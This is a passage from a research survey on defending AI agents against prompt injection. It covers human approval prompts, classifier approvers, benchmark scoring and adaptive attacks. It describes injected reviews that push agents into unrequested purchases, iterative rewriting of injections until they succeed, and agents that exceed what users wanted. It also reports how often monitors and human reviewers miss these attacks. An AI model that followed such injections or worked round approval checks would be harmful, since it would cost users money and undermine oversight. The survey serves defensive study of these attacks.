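Rules based on the type of action are harder to write for browser agents. A payroll tool has a specific function for paying a bonus, but a browser agent uses the same click action to buy a kettle as to open a menu. On WASP, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Kolluri and colleagues therefore classed clicking, typing and opening a new address as consequential, and scrolling and hovering as harmless. An agent that asked before every consequential step made 1.0 to 3.7 requests per task on average, depending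 on the model and the site, even though each task was only to post a comment or upvote a post.

Prudentia never asked the user for approval. The software replaced the text of posts and issues with variables, and the agent never needed to open them because the user's request already specified what to do. Its context stayed trusted, so every click complied with the rules. No injection diverted it in 84 test cases with each of four models, whereas the unlabelled agent was diverted in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. (Those rates must be based on a user who approves everything, the opposite of the assumption for AgentDojo.) Prudentia also usually completed more tasks, since it had no injected text to distract it. With o4-mini on Reddit, it completed 63.9% of tasks, compared with 36.1% for the unlabelled agent.

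WASP's user tasks are the kind that suits this method best. But when a user asks for a well-reviewed kettle, the agent must choose based on untrusted text, so it has to either have the reviews endorsed or ask before paying.

The rules also cover only tool calls. In one of the paper's example runs, the agent opens an untrusted email without endorsement and gives the user the password-reset link it contains. Because the agent takes no consequential action, the user sees no approval request and would have to notice if the link were fake.

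Somebody also has to attach the labels. On WASP, the researchers knew which parts of a page users had written. On an ordinary shop's site, the agent's software would have to work out where the product description ends and the reviews begin. WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets websites offer tools directly to agents, partly addresses this. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, a site can mark a tool's output as untrusted if it includes material such as user comments, and mark a tool as read-only if it changes nothing. Google's Chrome team advises developers to treat every tool as state-changing unless its site has marked it read-only.

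That default is sensible, but the website supplies the marks. An honest shop could use them to warn agents about its reviews, but a malicious site could mark a tool that places orders as read-only. According to Chrome's guidance, a tool's name or description can also contain an injection.

### What current products ask about

Commercial products mostly use rules based on the type of action. The line-up changed in 2026, when OpenAI set 9 August as the end date for its Atlas browser, less than a year after launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and to an extension or sidebar for Chrome. ChatGPT can also operate a browser on a remote computer (OpenAI, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*).

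| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Chrome's agent (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the kettle | Asks first | Cannot do it | Asks first |
| Opening a website | Asks for each new site by default | Keeps to the sites in a plan that the user has approved | Asks before sensitive sites, such as banks |
| Personal or login details | Asks before sharing personal details, and leaves signing in to the user | Asks before entering sensitive details | Asks before using saved passwords |

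According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm actions such as making purchases, sharing personal information, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages. Before sending sensitive information, it also has to explain what it will send, where and why, even if the user has already approved the website or task. In the cloud browser, permission to use a site is likewise separate from permission to take a consequential action there.

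Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bans making purchases, creating accounts, trading and permanently deleting files outright. Claude would therefore have to leave the kettle's checkout to the user. The ban also covers the gift card, and prevents that purchase even when the user would have approved it by mistake. However, the agent can never complete a legitimate order either.

For other actions, Anthropic lets the user approve one action at a time or allow everything on a given site. Even on an allowed site, Claude must ask before downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information. But the side panel's default mode is "Automatically approve". Anthropic explains that in this mode Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. Users who want to review every action must switch to manual approval. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*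 says that Claude cannot visit adult or pirated-content sites and asks before visiting financial ones.

Google's rules for its Chrome agent are close to OpenAI's. Ammon News' *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* reports that the agent asks the user before visiting sites with banking or medical data, signing in with a saved password, making a purchase or sending a message. It also reports that Perplexity, another maker of AI browsers, has released a model that screens web content, which is a guard rather than a confirmation rule.

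OpenAI has loosened some of its limits over time. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* said that the agent in Atlas could not download files, but the desktop app that replaced Atlas supports downloads. As late as July 2026, OpenAI told users to keep the cloud browser to public sites that required no sign-in or payment. The browser can now be used for tasks that require either, with the user's sign-in or confirmation. An agent depends much more on its confirmation rule once it is allowed to pay.

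### Who enforces the products' rules

Some of these protections are built into software. When ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches a login page, the user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser. The model never sees the password, so an injection can't make the model reveal it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the confirmation rule is instead part of the system message, and that the model has been trained to follow it. This lets OpenAI update the rule quickly and lets outside developers write their own. But it also means that a model that has just read the attacker's text decides whether the rule applies. Written rules of this kind didn't stop Llama in the concert-review test, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian don't report that Llama had any comparable training.

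The system card includes scores for how well the models handle confirmations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. GPT-5.5, its predecessor, scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94. OpenAI doesn't define these scores. If they are recall, meaning the share of required confirmations that the model requested, Sol skipped about one in 50 for financial transactions and one in 14 in general. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the tests included injections, so the rates under attack could be worse.

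Before each call to a site tool (a WebMCP tool in the desktop app), ChatGPT also reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. OpenAI states that instructions from a website cannot authorise a sensitive action. Like the labels in Prudentia, this rule depends on where an instruction came from, so it is only as reliable as the mechanism that tracks the source.

Another choice is how late in a task to ask for approval. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces Operator's instructions, which told the model to confirm the final step of any task with outside effects but not to confirm "before adding items to a cart". This spares the user several unnecessary requests when buying a kettle, but the review could also make the agent add a 99-dollar gift card to the basket without triggering a request. The agent would ask for approval only at the checkout, when the order came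 to 133 dollars, and the user would have to notice that this was too much for a 34-dollar kettle.

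## Do people catch the attack when the agent asks them?

Asking users protects them only if they judge the action better than the agent did. Kolluri and colleagues assumed a reviewer who stops every malicious action. In experiments published in 2026, people approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful actions they were asked to approve. The rate depended partly on how much information the request included and probably on how many requests they had already answered.

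### What people notice while an agent works

People rarely notice an attack when they have no reason to suspect one. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, participants chose a job candidate with the help of an assistant that had read a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% said they were confident about spotting risks from AI. Technical experts often did worse. Li and colleagues think this is because the experts trusted the agent's process instead of checking its content.

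Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, gives users much more to check. It shows the agent's plan and actions beside screenshots of the browser, and it asks for approval before an irreversible action. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), people who tried it said these pauses would make it easier to do other things while the agent worked. But a user who has been doing other things has to work out from the record what the agent did.

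Participants in one study had trouble catching an agent's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed a log that showed three items added to a pizza order, when the agent had added only two.

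The team then built a display to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve new participants used both the old display and the new one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that both came from accepting more right answers, and that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

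The marks may have caused some of this false confidence, because they showed what the agent had recorded. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. The samples were tiny and the errors did not come from attacks, but a hijacked agent's record could mislead a user in the same way.

The web pages in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were closer to an attack, because the researchers designed them to mislead. One page had a pre-ticked box for sharing data, and another slipped an extra item into the basket. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Supervisors avoided the trap more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper's text claims an improvement in 14.)

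Yet the supervisors reported noticing fewer traps, and several looked only at the item the agent chose. They often avoided a trap just by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, they almost always examined its action first. So a request for confirmation can get people's attention, at least in an hour-long session with few requests.

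### How the request changes the decision

Even an attentive user can miss an attack if the request leaves out what makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless.

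Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 approval decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact call, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
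| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether rearranging that information helped, since the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either display.

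Better displays also made people somewhat more likely to refuse legitimate actions, although this difference could be due to chance. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests that included one attack, people shown the last display would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests than people shown the short description. They would also be about 31 percentage points more likely to stop the attack.

People also approve actions they never asked for when these seem useful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. There was no attacker, and each request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach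 and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They approved an unrequested call to an airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. About a third approved a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for, so describing an unrequested purchase accurately doesn't guarantee that people will refuse it.

### Approval becomes a habit

Designers of ordinary software faced the same problem long before LLM agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions that apps requested at installation. People who dismiss the same message many times without harm gradually stop reading it, a process psychologists call habituation.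 But Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 field study found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design, so people do not inevitably ignore such warnings.

The largest body of data on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

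Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the stakes in the earlier kettle example, asking a user who catches only 5% of hijacks isn't worthwhile at any level of risk.

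These testers were not protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, so habituation may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. But its testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is more realistic than a test in which half the requests are harmful.

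Too many permission requests can also lead users to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, requests had given users too little information to judge them; some reports involved both. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

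### What an informative request contains

Hossain and colleagues propose that a request should quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its consequence in light of what the agent has already done, and link each claim to evidence. Suppose the agent has put both the kettle and the gift card in the basket and now asks permission to pay:

| | Vague request | Specific request |
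|---|---|---|
| Action | Complete your order? | Pay 133 dollars with your saved card? |
| Items | Not shown | Kettle, 34 dollars; gift card, 99 dollars |
| Recipient | Not shown | The shop receives the payment, and the gift card code goes to an address you have never used |
| Your instruction | Not shown | Buy a kettle for under 40 dollars |
| Source | Not shown | The agent added the gift card after reading a customer review |

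The vague request is accurate, but the user is expecting an order and has no reason to refuse. With the specific request, they only have to compare 133 dollars with 40. The line about the source also helps with smaller amounts, because a user who might accept a cheap accessory as the agent's idea would probably be warier if they knew it came from a stranger's review.

The attacker may influence the description that the user reads, so Hossain and colleagues take the details from a trusted record of tool calls and the source of each file's contents. If the agent changes the action after the user has seen it, the software checks it again.

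The statements of consequence in the user study were always correct, but a real monitor has to work them out. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed 7 of 120 violations and could not decide on another 6. They want the request to show such gaps, because a confident but incomplete summary could mislead people as the green ticks did.

A general security warning is a poor substitute for these details. Li and colleagues found that warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, and that the effective ones interrupted the work and were easy to verify. A shopper has no way to verify "This page may be unsafe", but can check in seconds whether they recognise the recipient of a gift card.

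### Letting a classifier approve instead

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking about far fewer actions. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In Claude Code, reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For riskier actions, a model takes over the user's role as approver:

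1. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
3. If the second stage blocks it, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Instructions injected into a review therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent can't argue to it that the user has already agreed. A separate detector screens tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text.

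Anthropic reports that the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In the experiment with testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands (937 of 1,053). People refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so also requiring approval from these inattentive reviewers would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

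The evidence on prompt injection is less clear. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the same models with no additional safeguards, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of whether an automatic reviewer stops attacks. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The attackers had optimised their text against an older Claude model, not against auto mode's classifier or OpenAI's reviewer.

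### Fewer requests or approval for everything?

The main argument for asking the user to approve every consequential action is that it doesn't depend on software recognising the danger, and a careful user knows what they asked for. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who examine every action, and still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. But the tester results suggest that few people stay that careful through dozens of requests, and users who turn the requests off lose the protection.

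Reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself make people decide better. Yan gave one group a model that automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed every action themselves. However, the study took about 11 minutes, so it could hardly measure fatigue that builds up over days.

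A third group set its own rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow each kind, forbid it or have the agent ask, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Postponing the decision clearly didn't make these users strict. When the agent asked about overreach, they approved it two thirds of the time, and they blocked only about 40% of overreach in total. Yan recruited part of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

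In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control much.

A better division of work would send people the questions they can answer better than software. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want interruptions at moments of real uncertainty, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that their monitor pass cases it can't decide to the user and state what evidence is missing. Anthropic gives a more specific reason to involve the user. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite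 the project's history.

The user knows whether they agreed to an action, which the classifier has to infer. Asking about everything the first stage flags would interrupt the user about once every 12 ordinary calls, which is probably still too often for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls a day. A shopping agent, by contrast, usually pays once per task, so it can ask before every payment and show the full basket.

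## How is task completion measured when the attacker adapts?

An attacked run has one result for the user and another for the attacker. The agent may complete the user's task, reach the attacker's goal, do both or do neither. If it does neither, it has either stopped deliberately or just failed. This gives five outcomes:

| Outcome | In the kettle case | User's task done | Attacker's goal reached |
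|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | The agent buys only the kettle | Yes | No |
| Hidden hijack | It buys the kettle and also sends the gift card | Yes | Yes |
| Plain hijack | It sends the gift card and buys no kettle | No | Yes |
| Stop | It reports the review and buys nothing | No | No |
| Failure | It gets lost in the shop's menus and runs out of steps | No | No |

The usual measures each add up some of these rows and divide by the number of attacked runs. The ASR counts both kinds of hijack, and completion under attack counts only safe completions. Some papers report every run in which the agent finished the user's task, which mixes hidden hijacks with safe completions. None of these measures separates a stop from a failure. (An agent that declines the gift card and still buys the kettle gets full credit, so the difficulty concerns agents that quit or wait for an answer.)

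### How AgentDojo and WASP score a stop

For every user task in AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a program that inspects the agent's output and compares the simulated accounts before and after the run. A similar program checks whether the attacker's goal was met, so if the agent stops, the run counts as neither a completed task nor a successful attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the complement of completion under attack as the "untargeted attack success rate", so every stop counts as a success for the attacker. This makes sense if the attacker only wants to disrupt the user's work, but it is harsh on an agent that stopped because it refused to send money to a stranger.

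*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) records three results for each run. One rule checks whether the agent reached the attacker's goal, and another checks whether it reached the user's. For the third, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the injection diverted it from the user's task.

If an agent stops early, AgentDojo and WASP both record no task completion and no attack success. If it follows the attacker's link, opens the account settings and only then stops, AgentDojo's checks would still record no attack success, while WASP's judge should count the run as diverted. The difference matters because a defence that stops agents at the last moment is more fragile than one that stops them at the first sign of an attack.

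The user-goal check in WASP tests only for the intended result, such as one more thumbs-up on a post, so a run can pass even if the injection diverted the agent. With OpenAI's o1 in one configuration, the agent was diverted in 85.7% of runs and completed the user's task in 70.2%. These rates add up to 155.9%, so both must have happened in at least 55.9% of runs.

### Two agents compared

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 attacked tasks, and a third never does anything:

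| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completions | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Hijacks | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Stops | 10 | 75 | 100 |
| ASR | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Completion under attack | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Hijacks as a share of runs without a stop | 33% | 20% | – |

By ASR alone, B looks six times as safe as A, and the agent that never acts looks safer still. Most of B's advantage comes from acting less often. When B acts, the attacker succeeds one time in five, compared with one in three for A.

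B has some ability to tell attacks from ordinary pages. Halting five in six of A's runs at random would leave about 5 hijacks and 10 safe completions. B has the same number of hijacks but twice as many safe completions. Comparing a cautious agent with random stopping is a simple way to test whether it can recognise attacks or just stops more often.

Which agent is better depends on how much money a hijack loses. Suppose a completed task earns 1 dollar, a stop earns nothing, and a hijack loses *L* dollars. On these tasks, A earns 60 − 30*L* dollars and B earns 20 − 5*L*, so A is better only if *L* is below 1.60. If each hijack loses 99 dollars, as with the gift card, A loses 2,910 dollars and B loses 475, so the agent that never acts, which loses nothing, is the best of the three.

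But most of an agent's tasks contain no attack. Suppose A completes 90% of those and B only 40%. With the gift card's stakes, A is the best choice when fewer than about 2% of tasks contain an attack, B is best between about 2% and 8%, and using neither is best above that. We therefore can't decide which agent to deploy without measuring how often each completes benign tasks.

### A careful stop and a leaked card can both score zero

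Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks (21,730 runs in total) and used a language model to search some of the logs for behaviour that the scores missed. They note that benchmarks for web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. Their logs contained serious errors of this sort, including flights booked with the wrong card.

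These benchmarks contained no attackers, but adding an attack success rate (ASR) solves only part of the problem. ASR counts a leak only if the leak was the attacker's goal. If an injection tells the agent to buy a gift card and the agent instead buys the wrong item, it achieves neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. It scores the same as if it had stopped, even though the user has lost money.

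Graders can also mark an agent wrong for abstaining when the benchmark explicitly allows it. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. But the agent software that Kapoor and colleagues used instructed them to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader scored the explanation as a wrong answer.

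Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how other benchmarks discourage caution. In WebArena, an agent that spends extra steps checking something risks reaching the step limit and getting no credit. In the database tasks of AgentBench, the grader compares only the final table with a reference, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that verifies it. Benchmarks can also reward doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, which was higher than GPT-4o's score.

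### Nobody answers the agent's questions

An agent that asks a question needs someone to answer it. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke AgentDojo's pipeline because it expects the agent to act at once. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation for sensitive operations could be an effective defence, but their setup could not test this.

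*Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence that converts text to images, handled the same behaviour differently. With its default prompt, Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero on AgentDojo, but in the logs it often deferred financial actions when the user had left out details. The researchers therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. This is a reasonable way to study the image defence by itself, but the resulting ASR is for Haiku under instructions not to defer.

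Such a prompt probably matters most when the user's request is vague. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks against particular defences, sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action most open and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. A sensible agent would also ask the most questions about these open requests.

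*BrowseSafe++*, the October 2026 extension of the BrowseSafe benchmark, similarly tells models not to pause for confirmation in one of its tests. Zhang and colleagues had models carry out a user's task under this instruction and, separately, classify the same pages as attacked or clean. On 19.74% of attacked pages, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the injection when classifying the page but at least partly followed it when carrying out the task. It might have stopped on some of these pages if the test had allowed it to pause.

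The alternative is a simulated user who answers questions according to fixed rules. This could change the comparison between A and B completely. Suppose 50 of B's 75 stops were really requests for approval, 40 for a legitimate action and 10 for the attacker's. If every approved action succeeds and every refusal ends the task, the results for B would be:

| How the test treats the 50 requests | Safe completions | Hijacks |
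|---|---|---|
| As stops | 20 | 5 |
| The user always decides correctly | 60 | 5 |
| The user approves everything | 60 | 15 |

As long as the user approves the legitimate actions, B completes as many tasks as A and has at most half as many hijacks. Testers can report these two extremes without knowing exactly how attentive real users are.

### Attacks that fail because the agent is weak

A low ASR can also mean that the agent was too weak to do what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". Across the configurations in their WASP benchmark, injections diverted agents in about 17% to 86% of runs, but agents achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Some of these goals took several steps, such as creating an access key and sending it to an outside address, and agents often clicked on the wrong things.

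An attack success rate of zero can be misleading, because an injection can divert an agent without achieving the attacker's goal. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-4o-mini to give text from tools less authority than the user's instructions, and no attack on it reached its goal. But injections diverted it in 53.6% of runs, and it completed the user's task in only 29.8%. In different agent software, the same model completed 75.0% of user tasks, and attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time.

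Debenedetti and colleagues found a related pattern in 2024. More capable models tended to be easier to attack because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after obeying the injection. The agents in both studies are now old, so their low end-to-end rates are poor evidence about current agents, which are much better at finishing tasks with many steps, including those set by an attacker.

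Testers can check whether the agent is able to carry out the attacker's goal by giving it that goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can add a key to a project only 20% of the time when its user asks, an attack success rate of 10% for that goal suggests that the injection worked in about half of the cases where it could have. This check also helps to separate stops from failures, because an agent that can easily add the key but does nothing after reading an injection has probably declined to.

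### How an adaptive test works

In a fixed test, every agent faces the same texts, and developers can tune a defence until those texts stop working. In an adaptive test, a program plays an attacker who learns from failure:

1. The tester chooses a user's task, an attacker's goal and a rule for deciding whether the agent has reached that goal.
2. The agent does the task on a page containing a first version of the injection.
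3. If the attack fails, another model revises the text, using whatever the test allows the attacker to see.
4. The tester resets the environment, and the process repeats until an attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

The result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses Success@*N*, the share of cases in which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. Each attempt is a separate round of optimisation and evaluation, which can include many versions of the attack text. In *BrowseSafe++*, an attempt is a single run of the agent. Ten attempts could therefore mean hundreds of runs in the first paper but only ten in *BrowseSafe++*.

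Chen and colleagues tested an attack called AutoInject on AgentDojo. A small model learns to write text to append to an injection, with up to 260 tries for each pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal. The table compares it with the most successful of six fixed templates:

| Target | Best fixed template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.60% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.48% | 47.97% |
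| GPT-5-nano | 1.60% | 11.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.69% | 12.59% |

They also attacked a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the model that Meta trained to resist injections. Five templates never succeeded, the sixth succeeded in 3.12% of cases, and AutoInject succeeded in 21.88%. (These percentages correspond to one and seven cases out of 32, so the true rates are uncertain.)

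Filters can also reduce task completion and still let adaptive attacks through. *AutoDojo* tested an injection filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a strong recent model. The filter cut the success of a fixed attack to zero, but it also cut benign completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack succeeded against the filter in 8.2% of cases, more often than the fixed attack did without the filter.

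*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence that withstands fixed texts may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it, and these results support that argument. One of its methods is an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly mutates the most promising injections. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not available. Their version did about as well as AutoInject against two small open models, but on GPT-5-nano's banking tasks it succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.57% for AutoInject. So when an adaptive attack has a low success rate, it may only mean that the tester chose a weak attack.

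### What 64 attempts did to web agents

The largest of these tests on web pages is in *BrowseSafe++*. Zhang and colleagues took 1,024 tasks and started each attack with an injection from their benchmark, where most injections come from real websites. The attacking program could then change the injection's wording, formatting or position up to 63 times. The search method draws partly on earlier automated attacks, including *MUZZLE* (Syros and colleagues, 2026), which also refines injections against the agent it is testing.

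| Agent's model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | State-changing goals, 64 attempts | Answer-only goals, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

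GPT-5.5 appeared about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 on the first attempt, but was about twice as vulnerable after 64 attempts. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 had identical attack success rates on the first attempt and ended almost 17 percentage points apart. Testing only one attempt therefore ranks the models incorrectly and gives attack success rates that are far too low. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

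An attacker with an answer-only goal wants the agent to tell the user something, such as a false claim about a product. Against the two most resistant agents, these attacks succeeded much more often than attacks with state-changing goals, and a rule that holds payments or messages for approval would never apply to them. The success rates for state-changing goals are a better guide to what abstention and deferral could add, since those attacks require an action that the agent could withhold.

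### Rewriting compared with repeating

Some of the increase could come from luck instead of better injections. If an injection has the same independent chance *p* of working on every attempt and every task, it works at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 64 attempts, Sonnet 5's first-attempt rate of 2.05% would grow to about 73%, and GPT-5.5's rate of 0.49% would grow to about 27%. Sonnet 5's actual rate was 30.66%, far below the prediction, while GPT-5.5's was 65.23%, far above it.

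Sonnet 5's figure can be below 73% because the attack can be more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. The first attempt succeeded on 21 of the 1,024 tasks. If the same text always worked on those 21 and never on the rest, repeating it would still give 2.05% after 64 attempts. If it were equally likely to work on every task, repetition could be expected to reach 73%, the maximum from that starting rate. Sonnet 5's result is between 2.05% and 73%, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting helped.

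For GPT-5.5, the program must have rewritten the poor original attacks into better ones, because 65.23% is well above the 27% that repeating the originals could achieve. The starting rate comes from only five successes, but even a true rate of 1.1%, near the top of the plausible range, would give only about 51% after 64 repetitions.

This is also why testers can't estimate the risk from a determined attacker by extrapolating from a fixed test. Extrapolation would have overestimated the risk more than twofold for Sonnet 5 and underestimated it by a similar factor for GPT-5.5.

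Defences can look much better at one attempt than at 64. Zhang and colleagues placed a new detector in front of an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, again replacing flagged pages with a notice:

| Attempts allowed | ASR without the guard | ASR with the guard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

The guard raised the average number of attempts the attacker needed from 9.7 to 17.0 (counting 64 for tasks on which no attack succeeded). It also reduced benign completion from 97.85% to 91.21%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many attempts a real attacker can make.

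### What a completed task says about an adaptive attack

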